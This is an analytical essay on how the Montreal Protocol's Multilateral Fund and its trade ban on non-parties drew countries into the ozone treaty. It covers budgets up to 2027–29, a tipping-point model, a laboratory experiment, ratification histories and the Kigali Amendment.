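By early 1999 donors had contributed more than $847 million, and the Committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The projects were expected to eliminate over 119,000 tonnes of consumption, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone, but so far they had eliminated only about a third of that.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a factory can take years to order machinery, install it and retrain its staff. The Fund's rules also forbid it to commit money before donors have paid it in, so late contributions delay projects. Article 5 countries were still in their grace period, so a slow project in 1996 did not put anyone in breach of the treaty, but it did mean a few more years of CFC emissions.

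According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries by December 2025, and 87 per cent of the projects were complete. The average approval was a little over $420,000 per project.

### The budget since 1991

The parties set an initial budget of $160 million for 1991–93 and offered $80 million more if China and India joined. They added the first $40 million of that in June 1991, and the total eventually reached $240 million. Since then they have agreed on a new budget, called a replenishment, every three years.

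| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, plus interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–96 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–99 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–02 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–05 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–08 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–11 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–14 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–17 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–20 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
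| 2021–23 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–26 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The figures up to 2026 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and the last row comes from the Ozone Secretariat. Adding up the totals would count some money twice, because each budget includes what was left from the one before. New contributions up to 2026 come to about $5.2 billion, from all donors over 36 years. The table does not adjust for inflation, so the $400 million of 2012–14 was worth much less than the $455 million of 1994–96.

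The 2024–26 budget was the largest ever, at just short of $1 billion according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35* (2023). Nearly half of it was carried over from earlier periods. Much of that sum probably came from $246 million due in 2018–20, which the parties had earlier decided to set aside for use after 2023.

### The 2026 replenishment

The panel's first estimate for 2027–29, in May 2026, was $1.28–1.76 billion. More than half was for HFCs, and most of the rest was for finishing the phase-out of HCFCs. By November the estimate was $1.23–1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The parties met in Kigali that month and settled on $695 million, between 41 and 57 per cent of that estimate. The $360 million in new contributions is the smallest amount since the Fund's first three years.

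Recipients including China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon had argued in July for a budget that matched the panel's figures. Rwanda's environment minister told the Kigali meeting that everything else depended on adequate and predictable money. Many delegates said afterwards that the sum did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

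They had a reasonable case, because some hard deadlines fall in the next three years. Article 5 countries must cut HCFCs to 2.5 per cent of their baseline, the reference level for the cuts, by January 2030. Most of those that have ratified the Kigali Amendment must cut HFCs by 10 per cent by 2029. A group of ten hot or fast-growing countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, must freeze their HFCs in 2028.

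According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the donors Australia and the United States replied in July that the previous budget had far exceeded what Article 5 countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates lead to large rollovers. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist".

Some of this criticism was fair. On the parties' instructions, the panel had measured each country's cuts from its baseline instead of from what it used. If a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes and uses 70, a 10 per cent cut to 90 requires nothing from it, but the panel's method still assigns it a cost. The panel also assumed that all 19 Article 5 countries then outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, and conceded in July that this was optimistic. Spreading the HFC payments differently over the next nine years lowered the estimate for 2027–29 by about $270 million,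 though most of that would fall due later.

But the panel also left out the cost of project management units and applied the 15 per cent foreign-ownership deduction to every manufacturing project. It estimated that changing both could raise the total by around 15 per cent.

The donors' argument about unspent money depends on what the $335 million consists of. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) describes this carry-over as "anticipated contributions due" from 2024–26, together with other sources, so it can include money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Only cash the Fund already held would support the donors' argument, because the Fund cannot commit money it has not received. At least some of the carry-over was cash, since the Ozone Secretariat says the settlement deals with unspent funds that the Fund holds.

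If the $335 million is everything left from the $965 million, the Fund used about $630 million in 2024–26. $695 million should therefore let it spend slightly more than before, but probably not enough to meet the heavier deadlines if the panel is even roughly right. The donors are assuming that the panel is far off. If they are wrong, a country that misses its limits can invoke the clause agreed in London and blame the funding shortfall.

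## How could payment and exclusion together persuade a country that neither would?

Neither the Multilateral Fund nor the trade ban was strong enough to bring in every country by itself. The fund covered only part of the expense of joining, and the ban did little harm to a country that could make its own CFCs. But a government deciding whether to ratify had to consider both at once, and their combined effect could be enough to persuade it.

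### A simple model

Suppose the world has N countries, and k of the others have already joined the treaty. Four amounts matter to the country that is deciding:

- *c*, the cost of giving up the chemicals
- *b*, the benefit it gets from its own restraint
- *s*, the side payment it receives if it joins
- *t*, the value to it of all the trade that the ban could cut off

Other countries' restraint doesn't affect what a country gains or loses by joining, because the country benefits from it either way. This makes free riding tempting. If c is 5 and b is 1, a country loses 4 by joining. Yet if there were 101 countries and all of them joined, each would get a benefit of 101 at a cost of 5.

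The ban stops trade between members and non-members, so it costs every country something while the world is divided. A country that stays out loses its trade with the k members, which is a share k/(N − 1) of the total. A country that joins loses its trade with everyone still outside, which is the remaining share. The difference between the two, added to the other terms, gives:

gain from joining = b − c + s + t × (2k/(N − 1) − 1)

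In a hypothetical example, N = 101, c − b = 4, s = 2 and t = 3.

| Others already inside (k) | Payment alone | Ban alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −7 | −5 |
| 50 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 84 | −2 | −1.96 | +0.04 |
| 100 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

When all the other countries have joined, joining leaves the country 2 worse off than staying out if there is only the payment, and 1 worse off if there is only the ban. With both, joining leaves it 1 better off.

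The payment is worth the same to a country however many others have joined, but the effect of the trade ban depends on that number. With fewer than 50 others inside, the ban discourages joining, because a new member gives up more trade than it keeps. At exactly 50 the two amounts are equal, and above 50 the ban encourages countries to join.

### The tipping point

With both instruments, joining starts to pay once 84 others are inside. This is the tipping point. Setting the gain to zero gives a general formula for it:

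tipping point = (N − 1)/2 × (1 + (c − b − s)/t)

With the numbers above, this comes to 83.3, so a country needs 84 others. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) has a formula of the same form, but its model has no side payments.

Raising the payment from 2 to 3 lowers the tipping point from 84 to 67, and so does doubling the value of the trade at stake from 3 to 6. But if the payment is smaller than c − b, no ban, however harsh, can lower the tipping point to half of the other countries. A payment larger than c − b can, but the country would then join for the money alone, without a ban. So a country that needs both instruments will join only after more than half of the others have.

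This leaves two stable outcomes. Either every country joins because it expects the others to join, or none does because each expects the others to stay out and would lose 5 by joining alone. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that staying out is the safer choice for a government with no idea what the others will do. If each of the others is as likely to join as not, about half will join, which is below the tipping point.

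The ban also lowers the amount donors have to pay each country, from a little over 4 to a little over 1 if all the others have joined. But a treaty that pays so little is fragile, because if even one member leaves, the rest lose by staying. With a payment of 2, sixteen others could leave before a remaining member would want to follow.

### Why the treaty needs a threshold

The standard economic theory of treaties predicts little cooperation without bans or payments. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, sets out a version in which at most three countries cooperate.

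A simple example shows how an agreement can hold together with three countries but not with four. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and making x units costs a country x²/2. A group of four does best if each member makes four units. Each then gets 16 from the group's effort at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8. If one leaves, the other three cut back to three units each, which gives the leaver 9. The leaver also makes one unit for its own benefit, which adds a net 0.5, so it gets 9.5 and is better off leaving. In a group of three, a member gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the group just holds together. Harstad notes that the stable size can be quite different under other assumptions, and that some real treaties are much larger.

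The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, argued that a credible threat to restrict trade may be able to sustain full cooperation, but only if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause. Such a clause means the treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it.

The clause addresses the bad outcome in which every country stays out. Suppose the treaty in the example takes effect when 84 countries have ratified. A country that signs early has no obligations and loses no trade until the 84th ratification. Once the 84 are committed, each of the other 17 gains by joining, and gains more as the rest join. Signing can therefore only help a country, provided the members keep their commitment.

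The number of countries required for the treaty to take effect matters. If it took effect at 50, each outsider would still lose 2 by joining, and the members would be left with the costs of an agreement that about half the countries had not joined. If it required all 101, any single country could block it or demand a large payment for signing.

A threshold does not help if a country never gains by joining. In the example without payments or a ban, a country loses 4 by joining whether it has ten partners or a hundred. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judges that this requirement did little to change their behavior.

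Governments may also prefer a participation threshold that leaves some countries out. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model the choice of threshold as part of the negotiation and find that it can lead to a treaty that only some countries join.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications under Article 16, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Weighting by consumption fits the model, because a non-party loses more when a large trading partner joins than when a small one does. Barrett and Dannenberg say the threshold was chosen with the tipping point in mind. That may overstate the negotiators' foresight, because a government in 1987 could have wanted the same clause simply to avoid cutting its CFCs while its main competitors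 did not, and there was not yet a fund to include in the calculation.

### Countries that go first

The countries in the model are all alike, which makes the start look harder than it was. Some governments wanted to protect the ozone layer even at their own expense. Suppose the 101 countries fall into three groups:

| Group | Number of countries | Gain from joining before trade and payments | Payment | Others inside when it decides | Total gain |
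|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 40 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Doubtful | 30 | −1 | 2 | 40 | +0.4 |
| Reluctant | 31 | −3 | 2 | 70 | +0.2 |

The eager countries' +4 is net of what they pay into the fund. They join even if nobody else does, so every country staying out is no longer a stable outcome. Their membership is enough to persuade the doubtful countries to join, and once the doubtful countries are in, the reluctant ones join too.

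Without the payments, membership stops at 40 unless the doubtful countries can agree to join at the same time. With payments but no ban, it stops at 70, because the payments cover the costs of the doubtful countries but not those of the reluctant countries.

Other numbers could easily give a less convenient result. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a world with two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffered. The threat of an embargo held together some agreements that would otherwise have collapsed. In other cases it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the two groups were.

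### Would the members carry out the threat?

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so a government thinking of staying out will ask whether the members would really give up the trade.

In the example, enforcing the trade ban becomes easier for members as the treaty grows. When only one country is outside, it loses 3, while each of the 100 members loses 0.03. When half of the other countries are outside, a member loses 1.5 and so has much more reason not to enforce the ban.

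Members need a reason to accept even a small loss from banning trade. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, finds that reason in leakage, the movement of CFC production to countries outside the treaty. The ban prevents leakage, so members may want it for their own protection. Leakage therefore makes their threat believable once they act together, although it also makes it harder for a few countries to act on their own.

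Protecting members from leakage has a drawback, because it gives them less reason to abandon the treaty when others refuse to join. An outsider can then be fairly confident that members will keep protecting the ozone layer without its help, which makes free riding less risky.

Leakage justifies only a limited ban. It gives members a reason to refuse CFCs and refrigerators from outside, but no reason to refuse coffee. A ban on all trade would hurt the outsider far more, but it would also cost the members far more. Barrett observes that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. In the model's terms, the members cannot simply raise t until everyone joins. This is probably the best theoretical reason for adding payments, which can persuade countries that a credible ban alone would not.

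If the threat is believable and large enough, nobody has to carry it out. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on imported steel in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start.

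He writes that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions have also never been imposed. This is too strong, because parties were banning imports from non-parties in 1990, when many countries had not yet joined. His point fits the later years better, when nearly every country had joined.

It also means that we can't judge the ban's influence by how much trade it stopped. A powerful threat stops very little trade because countries join to avoid it, but an irrelevant threat may also stop very little.

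### Donors can free ride too

If protecting the ozone layer is worth more to the world than it costs, side payments can leave every country better off, because the countries that gain a lot can compensate those that would otherwise lose.

Payment is difficult because somebody has to provide the money. Suppose there are 20 donors, it takes a payment of 2 to bring in one more country, and that country's restraint is worth 1 to each donor. Together the donors would spend 2 to gain 20. But a donor that paid the whole amount itself would spend 2 to gain 1, so each would rather the others paid, just as each country deciding whether to give up CFCs would rather the others gave them up.

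Barrett concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain if it has to rely on threats that countries would carry out. In his account, the payments in the ozone treaty changed the problem from whether rich countries would cut their own emissions to whether they would pay poor countries to cut theirs.

The trade ban also discourages rich countries from leaving the treaty to escape their contributions, because they would lose their trade in the chemicals with the parties. But a rich country could stay in and pay late, or press for a smaller budget, without becoming a non-party and facing the ban. Barrett argues that a treaty able to stop countries from leaving can easily stop lesser breaches, since these need smaller punishments and smaller punishments are more credible. His argument holds for late payment only if the other parties are willing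 to punish it, and it does not apply to a budget that the parties have agreed to keep small. The 2026 settlement was well below the expert panel's estimate, which is roughly what this theory would predict, although the donors also had their argument about unspent money.

The prospect of a payment can also lead countries to bargain harder, or to send negotiators who are reluctant to cooperate, as Harstad explains. In the example, a recipient that knows its membership is worth 20 to the donors has little reason to settle for 2. The ban weakens its position, because holding out means losing trade. In *Who will win the ozone game?*, Heister thinks that developing countries had a relatively strong position in the talks over payments but did not exploit it.

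He also regards their ten-year grace period as a source of instability. One possible reason, based on the model, is that a country can collect payments and keep its trade during that time while giving up very little, so its membership is weak evidence of what it will do when the real costs begin.

### A laboratory test

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the trade part of the theory. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and divided them into groups of five, with 20 groups in each of six versions of a game. The instructions never mentioned trade or the environment. Each player had a red card and a black card and handed one in.

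A red card gave two tokens to everyone in the group, including the player who handed it in. A black card gave five tokens to that player alone. Handing in red therefore left a player with 3 fewer tokens than handing in black, but gave the group 10 in total.

Each group could play this game in two forms. In the unlinked form, every player also received a fixed amount that represented free trade. In the linked form, players earned the trade money only from others who had handed in the same colour, so red and black players were in effect banning trade with each other. Full trade was worth 12 tokens in the "high" version and 4 in the "low" version. Without side payments, the formula above gives tipping points of 2.5 and 3.5. Red was therefore the better choice for a player only if at least three others played it in the high version, or all four in the low one.

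Every group first played five unlinked rounds. The groups then voted four times on whether to link, and played five rounds after each vote. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote could impose linking on the whole group, and everyone could still play either colour. The "multilateral" rule worked like a treaty with a minimum-participation clause. Linking needed three of five votes in the high version and four of five in the low one, and those who voted for it had to play red.

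| Version | Groups linking after first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups linking after last vote | Red cards in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

In the opening rounds, before anyone could link, players handed in red between 40 and 46 per cent of the time. In the groups that chose not to link after the last vote, the rate was between 17 and 36 per cent. Some of this gap may exist because more cooperative players were more willing to vote for linking. The comparison between the voting rules is more reliable, because the players did not choose their rule.

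Groups under the unilateral rule tried linking sooner, but their attempts failed more often. In the high version, 19 of the 20 groups tried it, and four of those failed to coordinate. In the low version, all 20 tried it, and fewer than half succeeded. In 15 of the 18 cases of failure, groups kept failing or gave up on linking.

Failure was expensive because the players lost trade as well as cooperation. In the unilateral low version, groups supplied more of the public good after the first vote, with red cards rising from 46 per cent in the opening rounds to 58 per cent, yet their average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens to 10.8. This comparison makes linking look slightly worse than it was, since unlinked groups earned only about 10 tokens in later rounds as their cooperation faded. But linked groups in this version did not earn significantly more than unlinked ones in any phase.

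The multilateral rule did better overall when trade was worth little. When trade was worth a lot, average earnings under the two rules did not differ significantly. In both versions, the worst-off quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule.

*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success required both agreement by a majority and commitment by that majority. The two extra versions of the game support this conclusion, because groups did no better than under the unilateral rule when a majority had to vote for linking but players could then play either colour. Players apparently needed to know what the others would do, and they could not learn this from a vote alone.

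The ozone treaty combined side payments with trade bans, but the experiment included no side payments. Its players were also identical. The experimenters guaranteed free trade to any group that did not link, so they could not observe whether a failed attempt to link would damage trade cooperation that had been working. Barrett and Dannenberg think a trade war could result.

*The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* (Sesmero and Evans, 2022) reviewed the literature and found little research on how trade sanctions interact with other incentives. In one model that combines payment and punishment, from *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, rewards are the better choice while few are cooperating, and punishment is better once cooperation passes a certain level. The arithmetic above is consistent with this, since a ban discourages countries from joining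 until half of them have joined. The ozone treaty's negotiators wrote the ban three years before they agreed on the money, but the ban on exports by all parties did not start until 1993, when the Fund was already running.

### Retaliation and fairness

The model already counts the trade that members lose under their own ban. A non-party could also retaliate by putting tariffs on the members' other goods. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from outsiders, and he assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that nobody would believe such a promise, because a country holds back from tariffs only if it expects others to do the same.

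Suppose retaliation would lower a member's payoff by 2 if every other country were outside the treaty, and by proportionately less as others join. The tipping point in the worked example then rises from 84 to 88. The gain from joining when everyone else is inside stays at 1, because nobody is left to retaliate. Retaliation makes full membership harder to reach but no less attractive. Retaliation matters most early on, especially if the countries outside are large.

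Payments may make retaliation less likely. Imagine a country that gets no benefit from protecting the ozone layer, would spend 4 on giving up CFCs, and would lose 5 if all other countries stopped trading with it. With a trade ban alone, the country would join but end up 4 worse off than if the treaty had never existed. Its government would have good reason to resent this coercion. A payment of 4 would remove the loss.

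Barrett considers sanctions acceptable against free riders but not against countries with no stake in the problem, and he thinks compensation helped make the ozone treaty's threat of sanctions fair. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett 2005) argues more generally that a treaty can be self-enforcing only if it is rational for each country, rational for all of them together, and fair. His later article on climate treaties warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement might only start a trade war.

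If he is right, the payment protects the ban as well as adding 2 to a country's gain. This is plausible but hard to test, because a government that dislikes a treaty for being expensive will usually call it unfair too.

### When the cost of joining falls

In the model, giving up CFCs costs the last country to join as much as it costs the first. In practice, the cost depended on what alternatives companies had, and the treaty led them to find more. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time, told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that industry opposed the Protocol right up to the signing and believed it had blocked the agreement. At an event he hosted in Montreal before the signing, company representatives disclosed almost no alternatives to CFCs. After governments signed, the companies looked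 again and found they had far more than they had expected.

Each country that joins enlarges the market for substitutes, which gives companies more reason to develop them and should make them cheaper for the next country. If every new member lowered the cost for the others by 0.02, the tipping point in the worked example would fall from 84 to 63.

This effect could also produce a tipping point without payments or a ban. If each new member lowered the cost by 0.05, a country would gain by joining once 81 others had joined. We would therefore expect a late rush of ratifications if payments and the ban worked, but also if the substitutes simply became cheap.

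## Who joined when, and what moved them?

Governments usually sign a treaty to show that they intend to join, then become parties by ratifying it. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day negotiators concluded it. The total had reached 46 when signing closed a year later. Countries that missed the deadline could still accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

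The counts below use the dates in Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. They include each country from the day it handed in its papers for joining, about three months before its membership began. They omit East Germany, which joined in January 1989 and ceased to exist the following year.

| Date | Parties |
|---|---|
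| 1 January 1989, when the treaty took effect | 30 |
| End of 1989 | 52 |
| 26 June 1990, the day before the London meeting | 58 |
| End of 1990 | 66 |
| End of 1991 | 75 |
| End of 1992 | 98 |
| End of 1993 | 131 |
| End of 1997 | 163 |
| September 1999 | 170 |
| 16 September 2009 | 196 |
| Since March 2019 | 198 |

Timor-Leste, the last remaining state, ratified the Protocol in 2009, on the 22nd anniversary of its signing. According to *Treaties and Decisions*, an archived web page on the ozone agreements, the Protocol and its parent convention were the first treaties in UN history that every state had ratified. South Sudan and Palestine have joined since.

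Most of the first thirty parties were rich, and neither the Fund nor the trade ban explains much about why they joined. The Fund did not exist yet, and they would have had to pay into it. DeSombre gives a commercial reason for American support. Companies in the United States expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Companies developing substitutes also stood to gain foreign customers.

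The European Community's twelve members had their own reason to join together, because the treaty let them meet their consumption limits jointly only if all of them became parties. Seven ratified on 16 December 1988, the same day as the Community itself, and the last member followed two weeks later.

### Developing countries that joined before the Fund

Just before the London meeting of June 1990, where the parties agreed to create the Fund, about 28 of the 58 parties were developing countries, give or take one or two that are hard to classify. Mexico was the first country to ratify, three weeks before the United States. The OECD wrote in 1997 that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the meeting, but the ratification dates contradict this.

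The OECD's claim holds up better if we weigh countries by how much CFC and halon they used. Its report gives 1986 figures for several large developing countries, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. Brazil, Mexico, Thailand, Venezuela and Malaysia, which had all joined before London, together used about 33,000 tonnes. China, South Korea, Argentina, India, the Philippines and Indonesia, which had not yet joined, used about 70,000 tonnes, including 46,600 in China.

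DeSombre makes a narrower claim, that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major users among developing countries to have joined by then. This leaves out Brazil, which used more than Mexico and had acceded to the Protocol in March 1990. DeSombre dates Brazil's joining to 1992, but that is when it accepted the London Amendment.

These early members suggest that developing countries did not join only for the money. Eight of them had ratified before the parties first met, in May 1989, when the treaty offered little more than a ten-year delay and a vague promise of help. At that meeting the parties agreed to work on a funding mechanism, and about twenty more developing countries joined over the next fourteen months. Some of them may have been counting on the money. Only parties could vote on the Fund in London, so a country that hoped to benefit had a reason to join before the vote.

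The London deal did not immediately speed up joining either. 28 countries joined in the eighteen months before the meeting, and 17 joined in the eighteen months after it. If the Fund made the difference, it must have affected which countries joined, or taken longer to have an effect.

### China and India

China and India made clear they would join only if they received adequate financial help. Both could make their own CFCs, so they didn't need the supplies that the trade ban threatened to cut off. They could also have weakened the ban for everyone else. DeSombre points out that if the developing countries able to produce these chemicals had stayed out, they could have formed a trading bloc with other non-parties. That bloc could have been large, since China and India together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population.

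China joined the Protocol on 14 June 1991, just under a year after the London meeting, and India joined on 19 June 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat's 1993 list, each country accepted the London Amendment, which contains the promise of funding, on the same day it joined the Protocol. Within a week of China joining, the parties added the first instalment of the extra money they had offered for the two countries.

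Many latecomers accepted both texts at once, so the matching dates prove little. What China and India said beforehand is better evidence, but a government that wants money has reason to say it won't join unless it is paid, whether or not that is true. Both stayed out until the parties had agreed to pay, which is what we would expect if they meant it, but also if they were bargaining patiently.

China also had commercial reasons to give up CFCs. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, according to research the OECD cites, while Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. Parties did not have to ban refrigerators from non-parties until 1993, so the treaty's product ban cannot have directly caused the fall. Foreign buyers may already have been turning away from CFCs, or the exporters may have had other problems. The OECD says the experience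 helped persuade China to bring forward its phase-out by five years. It may also have made joining more attractive, although the OECD does not claim this.

Indonesia's timing also fits the idea that large countries waited for the money. It signed the Protocol in July 1988 but did not ratify it or accept the London Amendment until 26 June 1992, a week after India acceded. However, the OECD's account mentions China and India setting a condition, but not Indonesia.

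### South Korea

South Korea offers the best evidence that the trade ban moved countries to join. In theory, it could have stayed out. Its own factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of what it would cost South Korea to adapt were also much higher than the aid it could expect from the Fund.

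South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. It joined the Protocol on 27 February 1992, while the parties were still considering a ban on importing electronics and other goods made with CFCs from non-parties.

The ban also threatened South Korea's supply of the chemicals. In 1990 the country still imported nearly half of what it used, and from January 1993 parties would have to stop selling to it. It might have built enough plants to replace those imports, but that would have meant investing in chemicals that its best customers were abandoning.

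South Korea accepted the London Amendment in December 1992, more than nine months after it joined the Protocol. If the Fund had been its main reason for joining, we might expect South Korea to have accepted both together, as China and India did. It also seems to have got little from the Fund. After it joined, its consumption rose above 0.3 kilograms per person, so it lost its Article 5 status. It regained that status in 1994 but accepted a resolution asking countries in its position not to draw on the Fund.

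South Korea's government could not have known all this in February 1992. It joined as a developing country and may have hoped for some money. The OECD lists other possible motives, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help, the ten-year delay, and signals from multinational companies that they would soon stop using CFCs. The OECD infers the ban's importance from what South Korea stood to lose, and quotes no Korean official giving it as the reason. Still, with electronics exports worth $13.5 billion a year, the ban is hard to dismiss as a motive, and the case that money persuaded South Korea is much weaker than it is for China or India.

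### The rush of 1992 and 1993

Membership grew fastest in 1992 and 1993, when 57 countries joined. Five of these were new states taking over the membership of Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia. The rest were mostly developing countries, many of them very small.

The ban on exports of CFCs and halons to non-parties took effect on 1 January 1993. Grouping the ratifications into six-month periods shows how closely the rush matched that date:

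| Period | Countries joining |
|---|---|
| April–September 1992 | 10 |
| October 1992–March 1993 | 26 |
| April–September 1993 | 16 |
| October 1993–March 1994 | 8 |

Five countries (Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru) joined on 31 March 1993, the deadline for non-parties to claim the temporary exemption from the export ban. A country that needed imported CFCs had good reason to settle its position by then, although it did not have to join and the timing could be a coincidence.

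Other countries tried to keep their supplies without joining. Twenty-two governments applied for an exemption, and few would have bothered if losing the trade did not matter to them. Colombia, the first to get one, joined the Protocol in December 1993. Victor thinks the threat of restrictions helps explain why so many countries joined.

The Fund may have contributed to the rush as well. The permanent Fund replaced the interim one on 1 January 1993, the day the export ban started, and a cautious government might have waited to see whether the money would arrive. Ratification also takes time, particularly in small countries with few officials, so some countries that joined in early 1993 may have decided to soon after London. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 could also have drawn attention to environmental treaties.

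A country that joined mainly for the money would probably have joined early, because it could not claim any until it was a member, whereas one worried mainly about its supplies could wait until just before the ban. The peak in joining around January 1993 therefore suggests that the ban better explains the timing, even if many of these governments would not have joined without the prospect of aid.

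### Did the Fund bring in the large countries, and the ban the rest?

The OECD thinks the two instruments worked one after the other. First the Fund brought in China and India, which the ban could not do. Once they had joined, the ban left non-parties with such a small market that practically every other country was better off joining. The OECD calls this an accelerator, and the same effect produces the tipping point in the model above.

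About fifty countries joined between India's accession in June 1992 and the end of 1993, not counting new states that took over an existing membership. This timing broadly supports the view that the large producers had to join before the trade ban could work on everyone else.

But China's accession by itself seems to have made little difference. Only six countries joined in the year after it, before India did. If losing China as a possible supplier had worried the remaining non-parties, we might have expected them to join sooner. Perhaps they were waiting for India, or perhaps the approach of the export ban mattered more than either country's accession.

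The OECD's account also gives little information about the 77 parties that joined before India, apart from China and South Korea. South Korea's exports were under threat because its main customers were parties. That threat did not depend on India, which joined four months after South Korea. For an exporter, a few rich markets may matter more than the total number of parties.

Several countries in eastern Europe do not fit either half of the account. Hungary joined in 1989, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria joined in the second half of 1990. The treaty did not class them as developing countries, so the Fund was a cost to them. Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland soon asked the other parties for guidance because they might struggle to pay their contributions in convertible currency. These countries may have joined to protect their trade with western Europe, or to move closer to it politically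 as communist rule ended. Either motive could have led them to join whether or not China or India had already done so.

The last 33 countries joined between the end of 1997 and universal membership in 2009, when the payments and trade bans had already been in operation for years. Angola joined in 2000, Afghanistan in 2004 and Iraq in 2008. Most of the countries still outside in 1997 were new or war-torn states, which may have had little attention to spare for ozone, whatever they stood to gain or lose. The Holy See, which joined in 2008, was unusual in giving its reason in writing. It wanted to lend the treaty its moral support.

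The OECD's sequence therefore best fits the large producers that held out for money and the small importers that joined around the start of the export ban. Together they made up much of the developing world. But nearly half of the parties before London were also developing countries, which joined before the Fund existed and before the export ban applied.

### The Kigali Amendment as a second test

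The Kigali Amendment on HFCs offers a rare chance to study payments while the trade ban is still far off. The Fund already helps developing countries cut HFCs, but the ban on trading them with non-parties does not start until 2033 (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*).

Most countries have joined the Kigali Amendment before its trade ban takes effect. The amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed to enter into force by November 2017, thirteen months after its adoption, according to *Kigali Amendment*, a page from the fluorocarbon industry. It had 163 parties by November 2024, 173 by July 2026 and 175 by October. Those 175 parties have over 92 per cent of the world's population, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

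The next table compares this record with those of earlier agreements. The 1997 figure for the Protocol comes from the OECD, which counted 24 states that had not yet joined. DeSombre gives the 1999 figures for the London and Copenhagen Amendments.

| Agreement | Start of its ban on trade with non-parties | Years since adoption | Ratified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, 1987 | 1990 (imports), 1993 (exports) | 10 | 163 of 187 (87%) |
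| London, 1990 | August 1993 | 9 | 136 of 170 (80%) |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | June 1995, for HBFCs only | 7 | 99 of 170 (58%) |
| Kigali, 2016 | January 2033 | 8 | 163 of 198 (82%) |
| Kigali, 2016 | January 2033 | 10 | 175 of 198 (88%) |

After ten years, the Kigali Amendment had almost exactly the same share of possible members as the original Protocol had, even though Kigali had no trade ban in force. It also compares well with the London and Copenhagen amendments. However, the London ban had little time to work before rich countries phased out the chemicals it covered, and the Copenhagen ban applied to chemicals with no identified uses.

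This is evidence against the idea that a ban must be in force before nearly every country will join. It is weaker evidence that bans don't matter. Unlike governments in 1988, the countries deciding on Kigali were already parties to the Protocol, with long experience of how it worked and officials who dealt with ozone, often paid for by the Fund. The Fund may therefore have made Kigali easier to ratify through what it had already built, as well as what it offered for HFCs.

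The terms were also fairly mild. Kigali requires parties to eventually cut HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent, not to eliminate them. Most developing countries faced no limit until 2024, and some still face none. Many governments could also see a large benefit. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the amendment will avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

### What the money, the future ban and industry explain

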